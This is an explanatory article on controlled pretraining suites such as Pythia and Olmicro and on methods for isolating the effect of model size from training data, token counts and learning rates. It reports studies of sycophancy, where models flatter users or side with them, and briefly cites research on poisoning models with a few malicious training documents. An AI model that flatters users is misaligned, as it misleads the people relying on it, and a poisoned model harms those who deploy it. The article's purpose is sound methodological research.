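# Controlled pretraining suites: isolating the effect of model size on safety-relevant behaviour

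## What a controlled model suite is and why comparing sizes needs one

A controlled pretraining suite is a set of language models of several sizes that one developer trains with one recipe on known data, so that size is the main difference between them. Researchers use these suites to study how behaviour changes with size, such as whether larger models repeat more of their training text or whether a few malicious training documents harm them more. The best-known suite is Pythia, eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which the open research group EleutherAI published in 2023. In November 2026, *Introducing Olmicro* announced a newer suite of five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, made by Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models with their data and code.

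### The vocabulary of training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces are called tokens, and each may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, counted about 25 words per 50 tokens in the corpus they studied. A model's "size" is normally its number of parameters, also called weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network.

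In pretraining, a network learns to predict each next token in a very large corpus. At each training step, the network processes one batch of passages, and the training program measures how wrong its predictions were and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. The learning rate sets the size of that shift. A single number, the seed, fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained every model for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each, which is about 2.1 million tokens per step and roughly 300 billion tokens per model.

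A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves at a given training step. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, a later round of training on instructions, preferences or rewards, turns the base model into an assistant.

### Why a difference between two sizes is not yet an effect of size

Suppose someone tests a small and a large model from the same company and finds that the large one flatters users more. This comparison alone doesn't show that flattery grows with size, because the two models usually differ in other ways too, and any of those could have produced the result. Statisticians call this confounding, where several possible causes vary together and the outcome can't be attributed to any one of them.

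Gemma 3, a family of open models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, has several such differences. Google DeepMind trained the four sizes on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The largest model therefore trained on seven times as many tokens as the smallest, but only about a quarter as many per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter model has no vision encoder, the component that turns images into input, and it accepts up to 32,000 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for the others. All four also trained by distillation, meaning they learned to match the output probabilities of another model, the teacher. A distilled model can acquire behaviours from its teacher that it would not have learned from the corpus at its own size.

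The models in the family's successor, Gemma 4, are no easier to compare. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes five models, four of them dense, meaning that they use all their layers on every token. The fifth is a mixture of experts that activates only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time, so either number could be called its size. The 12-billion-parameter model has no separate vision or audio encoders, and only the three smallest models had audio in their pretraining data. These differences are not defects, since Google DeepMind built Gemma to run well on many kinds of hardware, but they make the family poorly suited to measuring the effect of size.

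Safety studies often have to compare models that differ in more than size. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, a 2026 study of AI planning for physical tasks, fits a regression over 18 open models. Both the feasibility and the safety of the models' plans rose with parameter count, but safety rose only 0.45 times as fast. The regression describes those 18 models but doesn't show how much of either slope comes from the parameters, because developers tend to change data and post-training along with size. The study also counted all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. Counting only the active ones would reduce the size of a model like Gemma 4's by a factor of about seven.

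A trend with model size can reverse from one generation of models to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Higher scores are worse. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Both gaps were statistically significant. Something other than size must account for the reversal. The auditors suggested a change in post-training but could not confirm it from outside Google.

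One remedy is to test only base models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares architectures rather than sizes, did this because post-training could otherwise have caused the differences being studied. It also gave all models of a given size the same training tokens, data order, seed and tokenizer. Matching the training in this way matters as much as avoiding post-training, as a disagreement about sycophancy illustrates. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that sycophancy grew sharply with size, even in models trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports results from one of the same tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% is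 chance. Neither Perez's scoring rule nor his prompt wording closed the gap between the two findings. Outsiders could not trace the cause any further because they had no access to either company's training data.

Pretraining data is probably the most important thing to match. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models that differed only in pretraining data, only in tokenizer or only in architecture, and measured how a model's prediction error on one body of text relates to its error on another. Different pretraining data shifted that relation substantially, a different tokenizer slightly, and a different architecture hardly at all. Prediction error is not a safety behaviour, so the ranking may not carry over to flattery or memorization.

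Many researchers settle for comparing sizes within a family. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), for instance, uses a grid of families and sizes and assumes that architecture, tokenizer and pretraining mixture are fixed within each family. This removes the differences between companies, but whether it removes other differences besides size depends on what "family" means, and the word is used loosely. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, a family is any set of models from one provider, which typically share some features and differ in others. Pythia and Gemma 2 both qualify. Apertus, one of the families in the *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* grid, now includes smaller models that its developers distilled from a larger teacher at less than 20% of the cost of training the teacher (*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*,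 2026). Comparing those models with the teacher therefore means comparing two training methods as well as two sizes.

### Three requirements for a scientific suite

Biderman and colleagues set out three conditions that a suite should meet to be used for this kind of question. They checked six widely used families, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, and found that none met all three.

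The first condition is that the developer releases the models and trains them on data that anyone can obtain. Otherwise, the models might differ because of something in the data that outsiders cannot see. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured how much of the Pile, a large public corpus, various models could reproduce word for word. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller fraction than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, about one five-hundredth of its size. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile, but its developers had removed parts, added new sources and deleted duplicates. Careful curation may have reduced memorization, or a slight shift in the data may have changed which passages the models memorized. Without the OPT training set, the researchers could not tell which.

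The second condition is training provenance. All sizes train on the data in the same order, the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints, and a researcher can link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had been trained on by then. This rules out differences in what the models were trained on and when. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that data order can affect how much social bias a model acquires. The order is also easy to disturb. When training of the BLOOM models became unstable, the developers went back and skipped the passages that caused the problem, which left small, undocumented differences between sizes.

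Checkpoints also help to separate the effect of size from that of training stage. In Pythia, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more did better on tasks whose terms were more common in the training data, but only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. This pattern was largely absent in the smaller models. A researcher whose large model had stopped at 60,000 steps would have missed this difference between the sizes.

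The third condition is consistency across scale. Every model uses the same design decisions, these stay reasonably close to normal practice for large models, and the sizes span several orders of magnitude. The shared design makes it less likely that a difference in behaviour between small and large models comes from their architecture or tuning. The wide span matters because a difference between two neighbouring sizes could easily be noise.

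Using the same settings for every model size can make some models worse, because the best settings for a small model are often not the best for a large one. Biderman and colleagues used one layer design throughout, although the usual advice was to avoid it below 6 billion parameters. They accepted that their small models might suffer, but these performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. In their first release, however, three sizes used larger batches than the rest, and the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value for the others. They retrained the whole suite to remove these inconsistencies, repeated their analyses, and found that their conclusions held.

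### GPT-Neo as a stand-in suite

Before Pythia, researchers who wanted open models of several sizes trained on public data mostly used GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family that runs from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues, several of whom had worked on GPT-Neo, write that these models "strictly speaking do not form a suite", although people used them as one. The models differ in tokenizer, training code, architectural details, and the make-up and order of their training data.

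Two influential results about size depend partly on that use. Carlini and colleagues found that the share of test passages a GPT-Neo model could reproduce rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. With model size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted the four sizes almost perfectly. They left out the 20-billion-parameter model because its tokenizer and training setup were too different. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The largest model in their GPT-Neo/J group was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

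A close fit doesn't show that size caused either result, because any other property that grows with size would fit the same line. Finding the same trends in other model families is stronger evidence. Carlini and colleagues also saw memorization grow with size in OPT and Google's T5 models, and Lin and colleagues generally found the larger models less truthful in the other families they tested. Unrelated flaws are unlikely to push every family the same way, so the direction of both trends is fairly credible. The exact slopes are less credible, because the 19-point figure combines the effect of parameters with that of whatever else changed between one GPT-Neo model and the next, and we can't separate the two using the GPT-Neo results alone.

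### How few families meet the strict standard

Most model families that people call suites do not train every size on identical data in identical order. Ai2 defines a model suite more loosely, as a family trained "with a consistent recipe across several sizes". Its Olmicro models fit that definition, but the larger ones were trained on far more text, with totals ranging from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion pretraining tokens. The first models in Ai2's OLMo line had open data and code, but *OLMo* (2024) lists 2 trillion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model and 2.46 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter one, along with different learning rates.

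Even fewer suites exist for languages other than English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) examines how model size affects predictions of how people read Chinese. Almost no comparable resources existed, so the researchers trained five models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on one corpus of 30 billion tokens.

Even Pythia does not hold everything constant. Its smallest model used a learning rate about eight times that of its largest, because a rate that suits one size can spoil training at another. An effect of size in such a suite therefore combines the effect of more parameters with the effect of the adjustments they require. Biderman and colleagues also trained each model only once, so the suite gives little idea of how much a result would change if someone repeated the run with a different random seed. They estimated that training 25 seeds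 for each model would have cost about 10 million dollars.

### Five questions to settle in order

Making or judging a claim about model size requires answering five questions, and each answer narrows the choices for the next.

1. What is "the effect of size" to mean? A researcher can give every model the same number of tokens or give larger models proportionally more. The two designs answer different questions and can produce different trends.
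2. Which suite fits that meaning? The candidates differ in their range of sizes, their checkpoints, the age of their architecture and how much of their training data is open.
3. How should one measure the behaviour? The method can change the answer a great deal. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their test passages from a 6-billion-parameter model when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the original text, and 65% when they used 450.
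4. Is it necessary to alter the data? An existing suite gives results only for the corpus its developers picked. To find out whether a feature of that corpus causes a behaviour, someone has to repeat all or part of the training with that one feature changed.
5. How far can the trend be extended? Pythia stops at 12 billion parameters and consists entirely of base models, while the systems that most people use are post-trained and often much larger. As early as 2022, Carlini and colleagues noted that the leading models had more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-Neo model in their analysis.

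## Choosing how many tokens each size is trained on

The effect of size depends on how much text each model trains on, so the developer of a suite has to choose the token counts first. In a fixed-token design, every size trains on the same number of tokens. In a proportional design, a model with twice as many parameters trains on twice as many tokens. Pythia has a fixed-token design, with about 300 billion tokens at every size, while Olmicro's design is close to proportional.

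A suite cannot hold both the token count and the number of tokens per parameter constant across model sizes. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, larger models get fewer tokens per parameter, and keeping that ratio constant means training larger models on more text. Either quantity can affect behaviour, so "the effect of size" can reasonably mean the effect at a fixed token count or at a fixed ratio.

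### Two slopes from the same behaviour

Let B(N, D) be a model's score on some behavioural test, where N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trained on. Let s be the change in B when N doubles and D stays the same, and t the change when D doubles and N stays the same. Then s and t are approximately the partial derivatives of B with respect to log₂ N and log₂ D.

In a fixed-token suite, D is the same for every model, so the trend is s per doubling of N. In a proportional suite, D doubles whenever N does, so the trend is s + t per doubling of N.

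Fixed-token and proportional suites can show very different trends for the same behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of model size adds 4 points to a flattery score and each doubling of training data subtracts 3. A fixed-token suite would show a rise of 4 points per doubling of size, and a proportional suite, which doubles the data along with the size, would show a rise of 1. There are about 7.4 doublings between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, so the total rise would be about 30 points in the first suite and 7 in the second. If each doubling of data subtracted 5 points instead of 3, the proportional suite would show flattery falling by 1 point per doubling of size while the fixed-token suite still showed it rising by 4, and both results would be correct.

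Many model families fall between the two designs. If tokens grow as N to the power g, the trend is s + g·t, where g is 0 in a fixed-token design and 1 in a proportional one. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, parameters grow 27-fold and tokens 7-fold, so g is about 0.6. Between the first OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, g is only about 0.1. The trends in these two families therefore mix s and t in different proportions, and would do so even if everything else about the training matched.

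### Where the 20-token rule comes from

The most common proportional design uses about 20 tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) arrived at this figure by studying how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and a longer training run. Developers at the time mostly made their models larger without training them on more text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Google DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Pythia's token count reflects this earlier practice because Biderman and colleagues chose it to match GPT-3 and OPT.

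Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways. In the first, they ran each size with four different training lengths and found which run had the lowest loss, the measure of a model's prediction error, for each amount of computing. In the second, they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss fell and then rose again as size increased, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. In the third, they fitted a formula to the results:

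L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. When N × D is fixed, loss is lowest where α·a/N^α equals β·b/D^β. At that point, a 1% increase in parameters reduces the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens.

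According to the three methods, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, and the best token count as compute to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54. All are close to one half, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model with about three times the parameters on about three times the tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for the same tenfold increase. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens and one with 10 billion needs 205 billion, which is the 20-to-1 rule. To test it, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and Gopher answered 60.0%.

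On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions described above, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5% without worked examples in the prompt. Chinchilla is two doublings smaller and was trained on about 2.2 doublings more text, so in the notation above the 14-point gain is 2.2t − 2s. A large benefit from data or a large penalty for size could explain it. Mean toxicity scores on text generated without a prompt were almost equal, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. Perhaps neither size nor data matters for toxicity, or perhaps their effects cancel. A single pair of models gives one equation with two unknowns, so it can't separate the two effects. This pair also differed in optimizer and slightly in data mixture.

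### How well the rule has held up

Later work supports the figure of 20 but corrects part of the original calculation. The published constants for the third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, which contradicted the other two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure, refitted the formula and got about 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Chinchilla's lead researchers confirmed. With the new constants, the balance condition above gives about 23 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters and 18 for one with 70 billion, so the best ratio falls slowly as models grow.

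The original parameter counts were also ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) identified three ways of reading them, which differ by up to 15.2%, and found a best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter under all three. Adding the same number of parameters to every model affected the result more, because the best ratio then rose or fell with the training budget. This kind of error can easily arise when one study counts the embeddings (the tables that hold a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary) and another leaves them out.

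The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also differ from 20. *Neural Scaling Universality*, a 2026 analysis of why loss follows such formulas, sets both exponents to one third. The best ratio is then (b/a)³ at every budget, so it depends on two constants that a change of architecture or data can shift. If a change lowered b by 10%, the best ratio would fall by about 27%. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a consistent result from the developer DeepSeek, in which better data called for fewer tokens per parameter.

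The best number of training tokens per parameter depends on how much text the tokenizer packs into each token, but *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant. Bytes are therefore the better unit for comparing suites with different tokenizers.

A more serious problem is that the formula adds the penalty for limited size to the penalty for limited data, so adding parameters reduces the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on 10 billion tokens or 10 trillion. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that increasing size and data together lowers loss by more than the two separate gains combined. The paper allows for this interaction by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power. In one set of runs, this reduced the average error in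 predicting the loss of larger models from 1.48% to 0.47%. At the amounts of computing that leading developers use, the best ratios of tokens to parameters under the old and new formulas differ by a factor of 100.

For a controlled suite, the interaction between model size and token count matters more than the exact ratio of tokens to parameters. If the effect of size on loss depends on the number of training tokens, the effect of size on behaviour may well depend on it too, and a slope measured at 300 billion tokens may not hold at 3 trillion. A careful report of a size trend therefore includes the token count of every model.

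*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best choice only for someone who wants the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run. Even if the ratio were perfectly accurate, it would give no reason to think that two models at 20 tokens per parameter are "equally trained" with respect to flattery or memorization.

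### Tokens per parameter in Pythia and Olmicro

Pythia's equal token counts are very unequal relative to model size. Dividing 299.9 billion tokens by the parameter count gives these ratios:

| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter, leaving out embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 4,284 | 15,900 |
| 160M | 1,874 | 3,530 |
| 410M | 731 | 992 |
| 1.0B | 300 | 372 |
| 1.4B | 214 | 248 |
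| 2.8B | 107 | 119 |
| 6.9B | 43 | 47 |
| 12B | 25 | 26 |

Only the 12-billion-parameter model is near the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest was trained on 214 times as many tokens as the rule recommends. The small models are heavily overtrained by that rule, but the rule is about using compute efficiently, so this doesn't mean that the extra training harmed them.

The last column matters because embeddings make up almost three quarters of the smallest model's parameters but only about 6% of the largest model's. Biderman and colleagues name the models by total parameters but recommend excluding embeddings when measuring size in most analyses. Measured that way, the largest model is about 600 times the size of the smallest instead of 170 times, so the same change in behaviour gives a smaller slope per doubling of size. Slopes from two papers are comparable only if both used the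 same count.

Olmicro's pretraining tokens grow roughly in proportion to model size. The smallest model was pretrained on 423 billion tokens and the largest on 5.07 trillion, or about 1,540 and 1,880 tokens per parameter. Parameters grow 9.8-fold and tokens 12-fold, so g is about 1.1. The suite is far from compute-optimal, since its tokens-per-parameter ratios are 75 to 95 times that of the 20-token rule. Ai2 then trained every size on the same additional 200 billion tokens of curated data and long texts. Including those tokens, the ratio falls with size, from about 2,270 to 1,950.

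The scores Ai2 published for Olmicro show both the use and the limits of a proportional trend. On Ai2's collection of capability tests, the average score rises from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest, or almost 9 points per doubling of size. A line through the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, so someone planning a still larger model with the same recipe could reasonably extend that line. But the 9 points equal s plus about 1.1t, and the five finished models cannot be used to work out how much comes from the parameters and how much from the extra text.

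### Recovering a proportional comparison from Pythia's checkpoints

Because Pythia has so many checkpoints, a researcher can approximate a proportional design without training anything. Small models early in their runs can be compared with large models late in theirs, so that each has been trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Each training step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so a model with N parameters reaches 20 tokens per parameter at step 20 × N / 2,097,152. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, that is 28 billion tokens, or about step 13,350.

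The next task is to find the nearest saved checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues saved one at initialization, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The matches are as follows:

| Pythia model | Step with 20 tokens per parameter | Nearest saved step | Actual ratio at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 670 | 512 | 15.3 |
| 160M | 1,530 | 2,000 | 26.2 |
| 410M | 3,910 | 4,000 | 20.5 |
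| 1.0B | 9,540 | 10,000 | 21.0 |
| 1.4B | 13,350 | 13,000 | 19.5 |
| 2.8B | 26,700 | 27,000 | 20.2 |
| 6.9B | 65,800 | 66,000 | 20.1 |
| 12B | 114,400 | 114,000 | 19.9 |

Models with 410 million parameters or more match the target closely, but the two smallest miss it by a quarter or more, one above and one below. The ratio also can't go above 25, because the largest model never reaches a higher one.

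The second copy of the suite was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. That corpus has only 207 billion tokens, so the models begin a second pass through it after about step 98,700. At 20 tokens per parameter, only the 12-billion-parameter model would reach the second pass, which could easily distort a study of memorization. A ratio of 15 avoids this, since the largest model then stops at about step 85,800. It also suits the smallest model, which reaches that ratio at about step 500, close to the checkpoint at step 512.

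The more fundamental flaw is in the learning rate. Pythia's schedule for every model follows a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, then faster, and reaches a tenth of its peak at step 143,000. The small updates near the end of a run usually improve a model's loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of the run has not had them. At the checkpoints that match a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the larger models are much further through this decay. The learning rate is still about 98% of its peak for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 61% for the 6.9-billion one and 19% for the 12-billion one.

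Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with learning-rate schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the run, and performance dropped clearly once the schedule was more than 25% too long. For Pythia at 20 tokens per parameter, the schedule is 1.25 times as long as it should be for the largest model, 2.2 times for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 10.7 times for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and more than 200 times for the smallest. A ratio of 15 makes each mismatch a third larger. The loss in performance therefore falls mostly on the small models and would look like an effect of size. Hoffmann and colleagues cite the same flaw as one reason Kaplan's earlier advice favoured large models too strongly, since that advice relied on losses from the middle of runs with a fixed schedule.

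Comparing matched checkpoints probably exaggerates the benefit of size for abilities that improve as loss falls. For flattery, bias or memorization, the direction of the error is unknown.

Large batches add to the problem. Biderman and colleagues trained their models below 1 billion parameters with batches four to eight times the usual size. This did no visible harm over 143,000 steps, but it means the smallest model reaches 20 tokens per parameter after only about 670 updates. A developer who planned to train on that few tokens would normally use smaller batches and make several thousand updates.

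The sizes with the worst mismatch take the least compute to retrain. At the speeds Biderman and colleagues report, retraining the five smallest models at 20 tokens per parameter, each with a schedule of the right length, would take about 1,070 GPU-hours, compared with 136,070 for training all eight sizes once. A researcher could then test the new models and the matched checkpoints for the same behaviour. If the results are similar, the checkpoints are probably good enough for the larger sizes too, where the mismatch is smaller.

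### Which design answers which question

A fixed-token design suits questions about what extra parameters do when the training text stays the same, such as whether a larger model memorizes more of a given corpus. Each passage appears equally often and makes up the same share of training for every model, so a difference between sizes can't come from the amount of text.

A proportional design suits forecasts about the larger models that developers are likely to build, because those models will usually have more training text as well. The ratio of tokens to parameters and the growth rate should then resemble the developers' practice. Someone forecasting the next Gemma from the Gemma 3 pattern would let tokens grow with a g of about 0.6 and would have little reason to choose 20 tokens per parameter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and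 colleagues, 2025) used a proportional design to test whether a fixed number of malicious documents becomes less effective as models and their training sets grow together.

An unqualified claim that a behaviour "grows with size" implies that the trend has the same sign in both designs, so neither design alone can support it. Checking the claim requires separate estimates of s and t, which a proportional suite cannot supply, however many sizes it has. If D = kN and the two exponents in the loss formula are equal, the formula reduces to E + ψ/N^α, where ψ = a + b/k^α. Infinitely many combinations of a and b give the same ψ and fit the runs equally well, but they predict different losses at any other ratio of tokens to parameters. The Cerebras-GPT suite has this limitation because every model in it was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

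Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested how much this matters by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, formulas fitted to runs with freely varied sizes and token counts predicted the loss of new models better than formulas fitted to runs along fixed ratios. The researchers also derived a test that shows, before any training, whether a planned set of ratios is spread widely enough to separate a from b. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed it. One of the 13, with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200, had about half the spread it needed. By this test, with a typical data exponent of 0.28, a design with only two ratios needs the second to be about 270 if the first is 20. Most failures were mild, and the experiments cover only loss in very small models. Still, behavioural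 scores are usually noisier than loss, so they probably need at least as much spread.

The straightforward solution is a full grid, which trains every size on every token budget and gives each run its own learning-rate schedule. Two sizes and two budgets are enough to start. The four models show the effect of size at each budget and the effect of data at each size. If the size effect differs between budgets, size and data interact. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used such a grid, with 1 and 8 billion parameters and 100 and 500 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues used less compute than a full grid would need by adding runs with half and double the tokens at only their two smallest sizes.

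The main objection to a grid is the amount of computing it takes. Computing grows with N × D, so if sizes and budgets both increase in steps of four, the largest model on the largest budget takes more than half of the total. Videau and colleagues propose training only along two edges of the grid, with the smallest models trained on every budget and every size trained on the smallest budgets. In one of their two sets of runs, this took about a tenth of the computing of the full grid, and their formula still predicted the loss of the largest runs outside the grid to within about 1.5%.

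That shortcut works because loss changes smoothly, but a behaviour may not. In Pythia, for instance, the link between term frequency and task performance appeared only in the larger models late in training, and the two edges of a grid that take the least compute include no large model trained on many tokens. If a behaviour might appear this way, a researcher who can't train the full grid should still train at least one large model on many tokens.

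## Checking what a suite holds constant: Pythia

After deciding how many tokens each size should get, a researcher has to check whether the suite keeps everything else the same. Pythia is a good suite to practise on because EleutherAI designed it for controlled comparisons and published enough of its files for outsiders to find the faults. Some faults are settings that change with model size, and others are mistakes in the uploaded files. Each fault could undermine only some conclusions about size.

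### How EleutherAI built the suite

EleutherAI trained Pythia models in eight sizes on the Pile, which combines English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles, code and emails. It then trained the same eight sizes on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. A document counted as a near-duplicate if its estimated overlap with another document exceeded 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

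EleutherAI trained every model with the same tokenizer for 143,000 steps and saved 154 checkpoints of each. The table shows what differs between the sizes. Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that combine information from earlier tokens. The figures come from EleutherAI's *pythia-12b* model card and from the notes in the project's code repository, which the software index Ecosyste.ms copied in March 2025.

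| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | Heads | Width per head | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 0.0003 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 0.0002 |
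| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 0.00012 |

EleutherAI also publishes the tokenized, shuffled training text, with a script that writes out the 1,024 passages used in any given step.

The standard Pile is about 334 billion tokens long with Pythia's tokenizer, and the standard models were never trained on roughly a tenth of it. A memorization test that drew its passages from the whole Pile would include text from that tenth and underestimate memorization at every model size. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge anyone who studies the effect of the training data to use the script.

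The deduplicated Pile has the opposite problem. The models went through it about 1.5 times, so almost half of the text appears twice in runs that were supposed to contain little repetition. A fair comparison of the two copies has to stop before the second pass, but it isn't clear when that begins. The size of the corpus implies the step 98,700 given above, while *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) puts the end of the first pass at step 95,000. The published configuration assigns 96.9% of the data to training, and if the training program applied that split, the first pass would end near step 95,600. Biderman and colleagues compared benchmark scores at step 93,000, which is before the second pass by all three estimates.

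### Why consistency came before performance

EleutherAI used the same batch size for every model, although this was unusually large for the small ones. The main benefit for research is that models of every size have seen the same text after a given number of steps. If one model's batches were twice as large as another's, it would reach the same point in the text after half as many updates, and no pair of checkpoints would match in both text and updates. Large batches also made training faster, since EleutherAI could spread the smallest model over 32 GPUs instead of 4.

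Pythia also uses parallel layers at every size. In an ordinary transformer layer, the attention heads run first and a feed-forward network then processes their output. In a parallel layer, both work on the same input and the model adds their results together, which makes training more efficient. The usual advice is to avoid this design below 6 billion parameters. Following it would have changed the architecture partway through the suite, and any behaviour that shifted between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters could have come from the layer design instead of the size.

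The advice to leave embeddings out when measuring size is based on the embedding tables growing more slowly than the rest of the model. Pythia has two of these tables, one that turns tokens into numbers and one that turns numbers back into tokens. Their size depends on the vocabulary and the width, not on the number of layers. From the 70M model to the 160M model, total parameters grow 2.3-fold, but parameters outside the tables grow 4.5-fold. Plotting a behaviour against total parameters therefore makes the curve too steep for the smallest models.

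Leaving out embeddings also helps match models across families. Pythia's 160M model has the same number of non-embedding parameters as the 125-million-parameter models in GPT-Neo and OPT. Their names differ because the families count embedding tables differently. EleutherAI also renamed the Pythia models in January 2023. The 70M model had been called 19M and the 12B model 13B, so the names in early papers may not match the current ones.

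### Settings that changed between releases or between sizes

EleutherAI retrained the models to remove inconsistencies in the first release, which created a risk of mixing up the two versions. On 31 March 2023 it released the new models under the old names and added "v0" to the end of the old models' names. Someone who replicates a paper from early 2023 by downloading the model it names will get different weights from those the paper used.

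The v0 models also have misleading step labels at three sizes. According to the notes on Ecosyste.ms, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models trained for 71,500 steps on batches of about 4 million tokens, and EleutherAI doubled their step labels to match the other sizes in tokens. A checkpoint labelled step 1,000 has therefore had only 500 updates. The labels still work for comparing models at equal tokens, but using them to count the updates a behaviour needs would give twice the true number at those three sizes.

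**Learning rate.** Peak learning rate falls eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, which is mainly a problem for conclusions about memorization and forgetting. Lesci and colleagues measured how much better a Pythia model predicts a passage because it trained on it. The gain right after training on a passage was larger early in the run, when the learning rate was high. By the end of the first pass through the data, the model had lost its gain on much of the early text and kept the most on the most recent text. They suggest that large updates overwrite what earlier updates stored. If so, the small models may forget more partly because of their higher learning rates, and some of the growth of memorization with size would be an effect of the learning rate. Retraining the 70M model with a lower rate would test this and take about 510 GPU-hours.

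Parameter counts grow steadily across the Pythia suite, but the numbers of layers and heads do not. The 410M model has 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, while the 1.0B model has 16 layers and 8 heads per layer, with each head four times as wide. A trend in overall behaviour across all eight sizes can still hold despite these differences. Claims about internal mechanisms are less safe. For example, a claim that larger models use more heads for some task is complicated by the 1.0B model having fewer heads available than the 410M model.

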